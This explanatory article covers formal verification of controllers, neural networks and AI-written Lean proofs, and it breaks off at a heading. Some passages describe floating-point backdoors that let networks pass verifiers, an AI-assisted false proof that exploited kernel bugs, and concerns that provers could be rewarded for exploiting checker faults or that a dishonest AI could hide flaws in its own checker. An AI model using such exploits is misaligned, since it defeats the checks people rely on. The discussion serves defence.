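| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
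| Rectangle | Software | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Software | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Software | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

No safety violations occurred in any of the runs. Bohrer and colleagues concluded that the formal guarantees applied most of the time, which is true of the software on the two slower courses. On the fast one, the physics check failed 66% of the time, so the car's safety there was due more to the simulator and the controller than to the theorem. The model assumed that the car would stay within 1 m of an ideal arc. A wider tolerance would make the check fail less often but would also let the car stray further from its path.

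A controller could obey every speed limit by keeping the car parked, so Bohrer and colleagues also proved that a car still moving towards its next waypoint can always reach it. Proving this usefulness theorem took 589 manual steps in KeYmaera X, compared with 279 for the safety theorem. Each model needs these proofs only once, and people can then change the controller or settings such as the braking power without a new proof.

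The controllers in both studies were hand-written software, but in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the monitor provably prevented collisions. Their design doesn't need a fallback proved safe in advance, because the monitor checks the fallback while the system is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a system can keep the last safe path it computed and return to it at any time.

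### A proof that plays to win

In VeriPhy, people write a model of the controller and then prove it safe. With constructive game logic, they can instead get the controller from the proof. *Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) describes games between Angel, who represents the computer, and Demon, who represents everything the computer has to handle. A proof that Angel can win is a program that chooses her moves.

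One of their examples is a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter loses. The player who goes second can win if the number of counters leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The proof considers each possible move by the opponent. Whenever the opponent takes k counters, taking 4 − k restores the remainder. Starting from nine counters, the program in this proof might play like this:

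```
9   opponent takes 2, leaving 7   program takes 2, leaving 5
5   opponent takes 3, leaving 2   program takes 1, leaving 1
1   opponent has to take the last counter
```

Each case in the proof becomes a branch in the program, as in the proof about division. Angel's strategy can't rely on the law of excluded middle, because a computer has to carry it out. This restriction doesn't apply to Demon, the opponent, which need not be a computer.

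*Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) adds continuous motion. Angel chooses a car's acceleration, and Demon decides how long she must wait, between T/2 and T, before choosing again. Angel wins if she stops the car exactly at a goal without ever passing it. This requires a single strategy that ensures both safety and progress. Separate proofs wouldn't be enough, because the safety proof could be about a car that stays parked and the progress proof about one that always accelerates and doesn't stop at the goal. Because computers can't always decide whether two real numbers are equal, engineers may have to settle for stopping within a small distance of the goal.

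Bohrer and Platzer originally wrote these proofs by hand. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, a language and proof checker for them. A Kaisar proof is a program for the strategy with the reasoning written alongside it. The program can also take proposals from outside code, so a learned controller can play on Demon's side and make any proposal, while the proved strategy determines whether to accept it. Bohrer's thesis adds a tool that generates code from such proofs.

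This uses proofs as programs much more directly than VeriPhy does. However, Kaisar's evaluation measured properties of the proofs, such as their length, rather than vehicle performance, so it doesn't establish that the approach produces better monitors.

### Checking a neural certificate at run time

Someone still has to find an invariant such as d ≥ v²/(2b). If nobody knows a suitable one for a complicated machine, researchers can train a neural network to provide one.

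For the car, the quantity d − v²/(2b) is the spare stopping distance. It starts at 0 or more, is negative if the car has gone past the obstacle, and never falls below 0 while the monitor works as proved. Control engineers call a function like this a barrier function. A neural certificate is a network trained to serve the same purpose for a more complicated system. Training doesn't guarantee success, so somebody has to check the network, and a full check has to cover every possible state.

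*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks a neural certificate only at states the system could reach in the near future. This can save a great deal of computation. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a trillion points in six dimensions, while covering a single path at the same spacing takes about 100. At each step, the monitor calculates a region guaranteed to contain the system's path for the next few seconds, then searches that region for places where the certificate fails. The networks are piecewise linear, so the monitor can check each piece by solving a set of linear inequalities.

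The method was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and has to stay within its line of sight. Three numbers describe its position and three describe its velocity. An existing tool took 50 seconds to verify a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, and had not finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The satellite receives a new command every 100 milliseconds, and the run-time check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

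For the certificate that the existing tool couldn't finish checking, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A flawed certificate can therefore be good enough for the states a particular flight passes through.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that the monitor warns early enough for a fail-safe manoeuvre that takes h seconds. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, each check has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds, because its result can take up to ε to arrive and has to remain valid for another ε until the next result. The theorem requires every check to finish within ε, but the satellite experiment reports average times. Checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where a late result is also most dangerous.

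The theorem covers only the warning, not the manoeuvre that follows. The braking monitor's proof includes the braking, but engineers who use a neural certificate must supply a fail-safe and show that it works within h seconds. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that even a working fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

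## Proofs that assume a contract on the network

A monitor needs a safe command to fall back on, and for some machines no such command is known. In those cases, engineers can try to prove a property of the learned controller before they use it. They need a contract that a solver can check and that is strong enough to support a proof about the whole system.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split such a proof into two parts:

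```
ψ(N)     and     for every f:  ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))
```

Here N is the trained network, ψ is the contract, S is the software around the network, W is a model of the physical world and Φ is the desired safety property. The second part is a theorem of type (b). As with Komendantskaya's three lemmas, a solver proves the part about N, and people prove the rest in a proof assistant.

### A car in a crosswind

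The main example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a crosswind. At each time step, the controller receives two sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, the current one x₀ and the previous one x₁. It returns c(x₀, x₁), a change in the car's sideways speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 m per step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The car must stay within 3 m of the centre line.

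The contract is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

```
|c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25
```

To see where this formula comes from, let p be the car's previous position and p′ its current one. In the last step, the car's own speed and the wind together moved it sideways by p′ − p. In the next step it moves by the same amount, plus the controller's change c and the wind shift w, so its next position is 2p′ − p + c + w.

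With a perfect sensor, the controller could return p − 2p′ and cancel everything except the wind shift. The contract allows it to miss this target, as calculated from the readings, by less than 1.25. If we call the miss δ, then c = −2x₀ + x₁ + δ. The readings are x₀ = p′ + e′ and x₁ = p + e, where e′ and e are the new and previous sensor errors. Substituting them gives

```
next position = 2p′ − p − 2(p′ + e′) + (p + e) + δ + w
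              = −2e′ + e + δ + w
```

The old positions cancel, so the next position is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 m from the centre. The next reading is therefore less than 3.25 m, and the contract applies again at the following step. By induction, if the car starts in the middle of the road with no sideways speed and no wind, it stays on the road forever.

One step might go like this:

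```
previous position     1.0 m, sensor reads 1.1 m
current position      2.0 m, sensor reads 1.8 m
target for c          1.1 − 2 · 1.8 = −2.5
network returns       −2.0, so δ = 0.5
wind shift            +1.0
next position         2 · 2.0 − 1.0 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 m
```

The number 1.25 is what remains of the 3 m after allowing for the wind and sensor error. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.3 m, the first two terms would add up to 0.9 and the network could be wrong by at most 1.1.

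Tools that instead calculate every position the system could reach, step by step, rarely cover more than a few hundred steps, according to Daggitt and colleagues. But the example is so easy that this task alone doesn't require a network. The one-line controller x₁ − 2x₀ meets the contract with δ = 0 and keeps the car within 1.75 m of the centre. A network would be useful if the car also had other goals, such as a smooth ride, which the contract leaves it some freedom to pursue.

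### The proof as a function

Here is the proof for one step in Lean, with distances in whole millimetres:

```lean
theorem next_on_road (c : Int → Int → Int)
    (contract : ∀ x₀ x₁ : Int,
      -3250 ≤ x₀ ∧ x₀ ≤ 3250 → -3250 ≤ x₁ ∧ x₁ ≤ 3250 →
      -1250 < c x₀ x₁ + 2 * x₀ - x₁ ∧ c x₀ x₁ + 2 * x₀ - x₁ < 1250)
    (p p' e e' w : Int)
    (hp : -3000 < p ∧ p < 3000) (hp' : -3000 < p' ∧ p' < 3000)
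    (he : -250 ≤ e ∧ e ≤ 250) (he' : -250 ≤ e' ∧ e' ≤ 250)
    (hw : -1000 ≤ w ∧ w ≤ 1000) :
    -3000 < 2 * p' - p + c (p' + e') (p + e) + w ∧
      2 * p' - p + c (p' + e') (p + e) + w < 3000 := by
  have h := contract (p' + e') (p + e) (by omega) (by omega)
  omega
```

Under the correspondence, this theorem is a function. Its first argument, `c`, can be any controller, and its second, `contract`, is evidence about that controller. The evidence is also a function, and the proof applies it to the two current readings to bound how far the controller can miss. The tactic `omega` then does the arithmetic.

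To get a theorem about a particular network, we would apply this function to the network and to evidence that it meets the contract, which is modus ponens again. However, the solver's answer is not a proof term, so we can't pass it as the second argument in a proof assistant and have to add the contract as an assumption instead.

### From metres to network inputs

Networks learn best when their inputs are on a standard scale, so the software in the car converts a reading of x metres into (x + 4)/8, which maps the range −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1. The proof about the road uses metres, while the solver works with the converted numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking the two. Solvers for networks cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. A proof assistant can, but people would have to write the contract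 in converted numbers, and an image may require tens of thousands of them.

Their tool, Vehicle, lets people write the contract once, in metres, and translates it for the solver. If u₀ and u₁ are the converted readings and y is the network's output, the solver receives this:

```
0.09375 ≤ u₀ ≤ 0.90625     0.09375 ≤ u₁ ≤ 0.90625

find an input with   16u₀ − 8u₁ + y ≤ 2.75
or an input with     16u₀ − 8u₁ + y ≥ 5.25
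```

If neither kind of input exists, the network meets the contract. Someone who did this conversion by hand and wrote 5.75 instead of 5.25 would allow a miss of up to 1.75, enough to put the car off the road, and the proof in metres would look the same.

Networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone, so Vehicle also turns the contract into a training signal that measures how badly an output breaks it. For the car, this measure could be 0.75 for a miss of 2.0 and 0 for a miss of 1.0. Training with this signal makes the network more likely to satisfy the contract but doesn't guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

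### Four proof assistants

Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In all four, the network is a function with a name and a type but no definition. The proofs differ mainly in how they import the solver's result.

| Proof assistant | How the contract enters | Numbers in the proof | Link to Vehicle's record of the solver's result |
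|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | A command that asks Vehicle for the result | Fractions | Yes |
| Rocq | An axiom | Real numbers | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | An assumption of one section of the file | Real numbers | No |
| Imandra | An axiom | Real numbers | No |

The record contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof check fails until the solver has verified the new file. The record also lets people recheck the rest of the proof every few seconds without rerunning the solver.

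Agda has no standard library of real numbers, and fractions are adequate only for networks that avoid functions such as tanh. Rocq has much better libraries, so Daggitt and colleagues used it for their harder example. Supporting each proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle, compared with about 64,000 lines for training and solvers.

An axiom is riskier than an assumption limited to one section. If a solver bug let through a contract that no function can meet, the Rocq file would contain a contradiction, and any theorem would follow from it. In Isabelle, only the section that makes the assumption would be affected. A solver is more likely to wrongly approve a network that violates a contract some other function can meet. That error doesn't cause a contradiction, but the theorem doesn't apply to the network in the car.

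People must also trust Vehicle's translation. Suppose a bug dropped a pair of brackets, so the Rocq file contained x + 4/8 where the car's software computes (x + 4)/8. The proof would still go through, because it uses only the contract and not the network's internals, but the theorem would no longer describe the actual car. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's translation for the solver is correct, but not its translation for proof assistants, for which the 2026 paper gives a written argument that assumes parts of the compiler are correct.

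### A device that chooses drug doses

The harder example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

After a dose, the concentration rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it. The device has to wait at least until one dose has peaked before giving the next. Everything from earlier doses is then already declining, which suggests a simple contract:

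```
current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ limit
```

With the constants in the generated Rocq file, each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration, and the limit is 30. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give up to about 240 units. The proof that the contract keeps the patient below the limit is again an induction, over doses. It takes about 1,200 lines because it needs derivatives to find the peak concentration. Marabou verified that the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, meets the contract. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant, covering unlimited time and continuous change.

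Near the limit, the contract that Marabou checks is slightly weaker than the one the main theorem assumes. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the researchers had to adapt the contract. In the generated file, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network only has to keep its dose below 0.001. For a patient exactly at the limit, a dose of almost that size could raise the calculated peak to about 30.00004. This excess is medically irrelevant, but the theorem's contract allows none.

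The contract's input ranges matter more in practice. They cover adults who weigh between 50 and 100 kg, so the solver's result doesn't apply to a patient of 110 kg, and other software has to reject such inputs. The theorem also assumes fixed rates of absorption and elimination, so the real concentration can exceed the limit if a patient eliminates the drug more slowly. A network that always gives a tiny dose also meets the contract, even though it doesn't treat anyone's infection.

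### Checking the solver's answer

Both examples depend on the solver Marabou, and there is even less reason to trust some of its competitors without checking. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code and describe as "vibe-coded". The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When solvers disagree, the organisers count a claim of safety as wrong only if another solver produces a valid counterexample.

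A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The answer "no counterexample exists" needs a certificate. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and an output y = f₁ + f₂. The neurons compute f₁ = max(x, 0) and f₂ = max(−x, 0), so y is the absolute value of x. Suppose the contract is that y stays below 1.5. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, when it passes its input through. In each case, the whole network is linear:

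```
first neuron off               y = f₂        at most 1
first on, second off           y = x         at most 1
both on                        y = x − x     exactly 0
```

None of these cases allows y ≥ 1.5. The certificate contains this tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each case. If we multiply the equations and inequalities by them and add the results, the variables cancel and leave an impossible statement. In the first case, for example, adding y ≥ 1.5, y = f₂ and f₂ ≤ 1 gives 0 ≥ 0.5. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver may need a long search to find them, but a checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing.

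The proved checker for Marabou in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect its decisions. It accepted all 456 certificates in the tests, which covered one network with 137 neurons that predicts collisions and others with 32 neurons that steer a robot. Marabou took between 5 and 6 seconds per question on average, the proved checker took about 25 seconds, and an unproved checker in C++ took at most 0.03 seconds.

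The proof doesn't yet cover some of the shortcuts Marabou uses on larger problems, and the researchers turned these off for the test. Vehicle doesn't use the checker yet, so the crosswind and dosing theorems still rely on Marabou being right.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a perfect certificate is about a network in exact arithmetic, while the one in the car rounds its results. The effect of rounding can depend on the order of the operations and the number format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give these examples:

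```
2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴     0 with 32-bit numbers, 1 with 64-bit numbers
2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³     0 with 64-bit numbers
2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1     1 with 64-bit numbers
```

An attacker can build a sum like this into a network and use it as a switch. The network then behaves well in exact arithmetic, and perhaps on the developer's computer, but misbehaves on the hardware where people use it. Szász and colleagues built networks with such backdoors, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't compute in exact arithmetic. Five years earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had warned about developers who accept a stranger's network because it passed verification.

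Rounding causes conflicting results even without an attacker. Earlier editions of the solver competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance. One solver could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026, a counterexample must meet the specification exactly, on one fixed software version, to overrule another solver's proof. Borderline cases can still give different results on other systems.

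For the car, engineers could ask the solver to prove a limit of 1.24 where the road proof needs 1.25. That leaves 0.01 for rounding, which is plenty for most small networks. But someone still has to prove that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01, and that claim is false for a network with a backdoor. Engineers could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which makes the rounding error easier to bound.

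### A network with one meaning in Lean

Vehicle keeps the network outside the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, since PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, has about 3,500 operations and earlier attempts to put trained networks into proof assistants supported only three. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system in which developers define a network once in the proof assistant Lean, then use that definition to run it, train it and prove things about it. They don't have to export the network to another format, which a solver can interpret slightly differently.

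TorchLean defines a network as a graph of basic operations, such as multiplying by a matrix. It can evaluate that graph with real numbers, with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, or with ranges of numbers. Some parts of TorchLean come with proofs, and others are interfaces to outside software.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Training calculates the correct gradients, for supported operations in exact arithmetic | Proved |
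| Ranges passed through the graph contain every possible output | Proved for a core set of operations |
| The 32-bit model follows the stated rounding rules | Proved for basic arithmetic without overflow |
| The processor matches the 32-bit model | Trusted or tested |
| Graphics-card code computes the same operations | Trusted or tested |
| Outside libraries give correct bounds for functions such as exponentials | Trusted |

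George and colleagues tested 30 properties, each stating that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could not change a network's answer. The simplest method in Lean, which passes ranges through the network, proved none of them. This method easily loses information. In the two-neuron network above, it would give an upper bound of 1 for each neuron and 2 for y, although y never exceeds 1. A better method in Lean proved 6 of the 30 properties, while an outside program proved 13. The Lean runs used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot inspect, so even these 6 results require some trust in that arithmetic. A Python script had also converted the networks for Lean, so a little of the export problem remains.

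Precise arithmetic is also slow. In one stage of training a controller, TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds with its 32-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds or so that ordinary Python took. For now, TorchLean is more useful for stating exactly what a proof covers than for verifying large networks.

### How large the network can be

The largest networks that researchers had verified entirely inside a proof assistant by 2025 had a few hundred neurons, according to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues. Specialised solvers go much further. These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

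| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu, the aircraft adviser | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators combined with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

Solvers may not answer every question about these networks in the time allowed. The number of parameters can also be misleading, because the questions asked about a large network may be narrow. Those about VGG16 concern changes to the pixels of one image, and the easiest allow only one pixel to change. The crosswind contract is a much stronger statement because it covers every pair of readings on the road.

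The image generators are a clever way to write a contract for a camera. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The solver checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance. A braking monitor needs this kind of error bound when its distance comes from a camera, but the bound covers only images the generator can produce, and cameras on real streets capture many others.

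The vision transformers are the models in the table most similar to language models. Their designers had to cut them down to two or three layers so that solvers might be able to handle them, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The questions allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than these models. Gross and colleagues had to sacrifice accuracy to save computation in their proofs about one-layer transformers, and their results don't suggest an easy way to scale proofs to that size.

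Faster solvers wouldn't supply the missing specification either, and Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of one makes their method hard to apply to language. People can write some contracts for a language model, such as "never propose a payment above 500 euros". But a model that reads untrusted invoices may well break this rule for some input, in which case no one can prove that it satisfies the contract. The payment gate avoids this problem, so contracts are more useful for small controllers than for language models.

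## Checking the answer instead of the model

Nobody can prove that a language model always answers correctly, but for some questions people can check each answer before they use it. The model returns an answer y to a question x, together with a certificate w (also called a witness), which is evidence that y is right. A small program then checks the evidence. The theorem people need about this program is of type (c), with the certificate added:

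```
for every x, y and w:   check(x, y, w) = accept → Right(x, y)
```

A certifying algorithm is a program that delivers a certificate with every answer. A language model can do the same, and a checker rejects its answer if the certificate is missing or wrong.

### Short and long certificates

Suppose an office asks a model whether any roster for Monday can satisfy three rules. Ana or Ben must work, Ben must work if Ana does, and Ana must work if Ben does. The model outputs "yes" with a certificate, which is a roster on which both work. The checker only has to test that roster against each rule.

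Now the office adds a fourth rule, that they can't both work because there is only one desk. The right answer is no, and the certificate has to rule out every possible roster. With two people there are only four, but with 300 people there are more than 10⁹⁰. Instead of listing rosters, the model can combine the rules until they contradict each other:

```
1   Ana or Ben
2   not Ana, or Ben
3   Ana, or not Ben
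4   not Ana, or not Ben
5   Ben                    from 1 and 2
6   not Ben                from 3 and 4
7   contradiction          from 5 and 6
```

Every step uses a rule called resolution, which derives "q or r" from "p or q" and "not p, or r". In line 5, p is "Ana works", and q and r are both "Ben works". In Lean, the proof that resolution is valid is a function with three cases:

```lean
theorem resolve (p q r : Prop) : p ∨ q → ¬p ∨ r → q ∨ r
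  | .inl hp, .inl hn => absurd hp hn
  | .inl _,  .inr hr => .inr hr
  | .inr hq, _       => .inl hq
```

To prove a whole checker correct, people must also show that its code applies this rule properly to lists of any length. They can then trust every "no" it accepts.

A certificate that a problem has no solution can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to study whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible up to n = 7,824, and the certificate is a list of colours that fits in less than a kilobyte. It is impossible for n = 7,825, and the solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes.

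A certificate's length also depends on which rules of inference it may use. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes at one pigeon per hole. A proof by induction takes a few lines. A richer logic can shorten certificates considerably, but it needs a more complicated checker, which is more likely to have faults.

### Which answers can have a certificate

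| Question and answer | Certificate | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Is 8,633 prime? No | The factors 89 and 97 | Multiplies them |
| Can a roster satisfy these rules? Yes | A roster | Tests each rule |
| Can a roster satisfy these rules? No | Steps that lead to a contradiction | Checks each step |
| Does this program meet its specification? Yes | A formal proof | Checks the proof |
| What does this contract say? A summary | None for the whole summary | |
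| Should I take this job? Advice | None | |

Marabou's certificates for neural networks, which Desmartin and colleagues' proved checker tests, are another example of a long "no".

A certificate can cover some properties of a contract summary. The model could attach a passage from the contract to each sentence of the summary, and a simple program could confirm that every passage appears in the contract. But the summary might still misstate a passage or leave out the penalty clause. Advice is even harder to certify, because its correctness depends on what the person wants and on what happens later.

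Some questions have a precise right answer but no practical certificate. For example, a proof that a chess move is the best in its position might have to cover an astronomical number of games.

The checker also needs the right rules. If Ben is on holiday and the model leaves this out when it turns the office's emails into rules, it can return a valid certificate for a roster that nobody can use. So people have to write the rules, or at least read them.

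### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

AI theorem proving is the largest working example of this approach. The question is whether a formal statement is true, the certificate is a proof, and the checker is the kernel of a proof assistant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a small verifier also checks claims from an untrusted party.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents needed 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. Their proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture,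 which is about packing spheres, took 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

How the proof was produced and written doesn't affect whether it is valid. The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes an agent that had approved a false lemma because it cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation. The agent noticed its error only after another agent objected. People wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, and the published proof has no comments. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of definitions and proofs from elsewhere in the project.

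Checking the proof still took some care, because the agents' platform had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that any other theorems used in its proof were true. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both pass without either being proved. To rule this out, the team recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project, which takes almost six hours to build on 96 processor cores. Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for suspect proofs, confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. The team also ran nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, compiled the proof himself and ran comparator on it, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

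Somebody also has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's theorem that allows any natural numbers instead of only positive ones. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. That mistake would be easy to discover because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse, since Lean would still accept the proof.

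Some statements are long. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. As of November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was the right one was that Axiom had managed to prove it.

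### The July "disproof"

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a complicated kind of type definition. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood, from which any statement follows, including the Collatz conjecture itself. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

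Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel left out, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and contained an unrelated fault that the current version no longer had. The disproof got through only because it exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda fault.

Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found other programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a fault in a string function outside the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that people found faults in other checkers and proof assistants around the same time. He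 attributes this to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs.

Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the false proof, but Kumar's files sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some users therefore suggested restricting the features that make this possible. De Moura disagreed because a dishonest author has other ways to bypass the front end. The kernel has to reject anything invalid, however it gets there.

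Some people also feared that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel fault instead. In December, Breitner wrote that he hadn't yet seen an agent try this without being asked. But the problem can arise without any intent to cheat. If developers train a prover by rewarding every proof the kernel accepts, they also reward any false proof that exploits a fault.

### A checker with its own proof

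A false proof is less likely to pass several independent checkers than just one, and by December 2026 Lean had 36 checkers. Breitner wanted a checker that provably never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Breitner's first attempt was a certifying algorithm. In late July, he had Claude start modifying nanoda so that it justified each step in a small, separate logic based on set theory. If a bug led to a bad step, that step would have no justification. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

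He then took the other approach, a single proof that covers everything the checker will ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced the result, con-leche, in October. Claude wrote both the checker, in Lean, and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. It assigns the empty set to falsehood, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of falsehood, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set.

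The proof doesn't run when the checker does, so it doesn't slow it down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Hales cites a somewhat reassuring 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and back again if the set theory also has certain very large sets.

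The circularity is more troubling. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so if that kernel has another fault, it may have accepted a faulty proof that its replacement is sound. This would matter only if con-leche also had a fault and the official kernel missed the mistake in the proof that hides that fault. An honest author is very unlikely to cause this by accident, but a dishonest AI that wrote both the checker and the proof could try to cause it deliberately. It therefore makes sense to recheck the proof with nanoda and other kernels that people wrote separately. Rechecking it with con-leche itself is less convincing, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself.

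The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the library it uses for large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler. With Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, he proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs together protect against some faults but not others:

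| Possible fault | Does checking with both con-leche and con-ron help? |
|---|---|
| Programming mistake in the official kernel | Yes, unless it let through a bad proof about con-leche |
| Mistake in Lean's compiler or number library | Yes, unless Rust's has the same mistake |
| Bad soundness proof that the official kernel accepted | No, both programs depend on this proof |
| Inconsistent set theory | No |
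| Statement that doesn't mean what people think | No |

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is an older checker that is also written in Lean, but he based it directly on the official kernel's code. According to *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's own description, it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. It did have the July fault. *Lean4Lean*, a 2026 paper on the checker, reports that it runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

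This resemblance makes lean4lean less useful as an independent check, but it also means that a finished proof about lean4lean would reveal more about the official kernel than con-leche's proof does. In July, Carneiro's proof did not yet cover the part with the fault, and de Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the fault. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

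### The Riemann hypothesis

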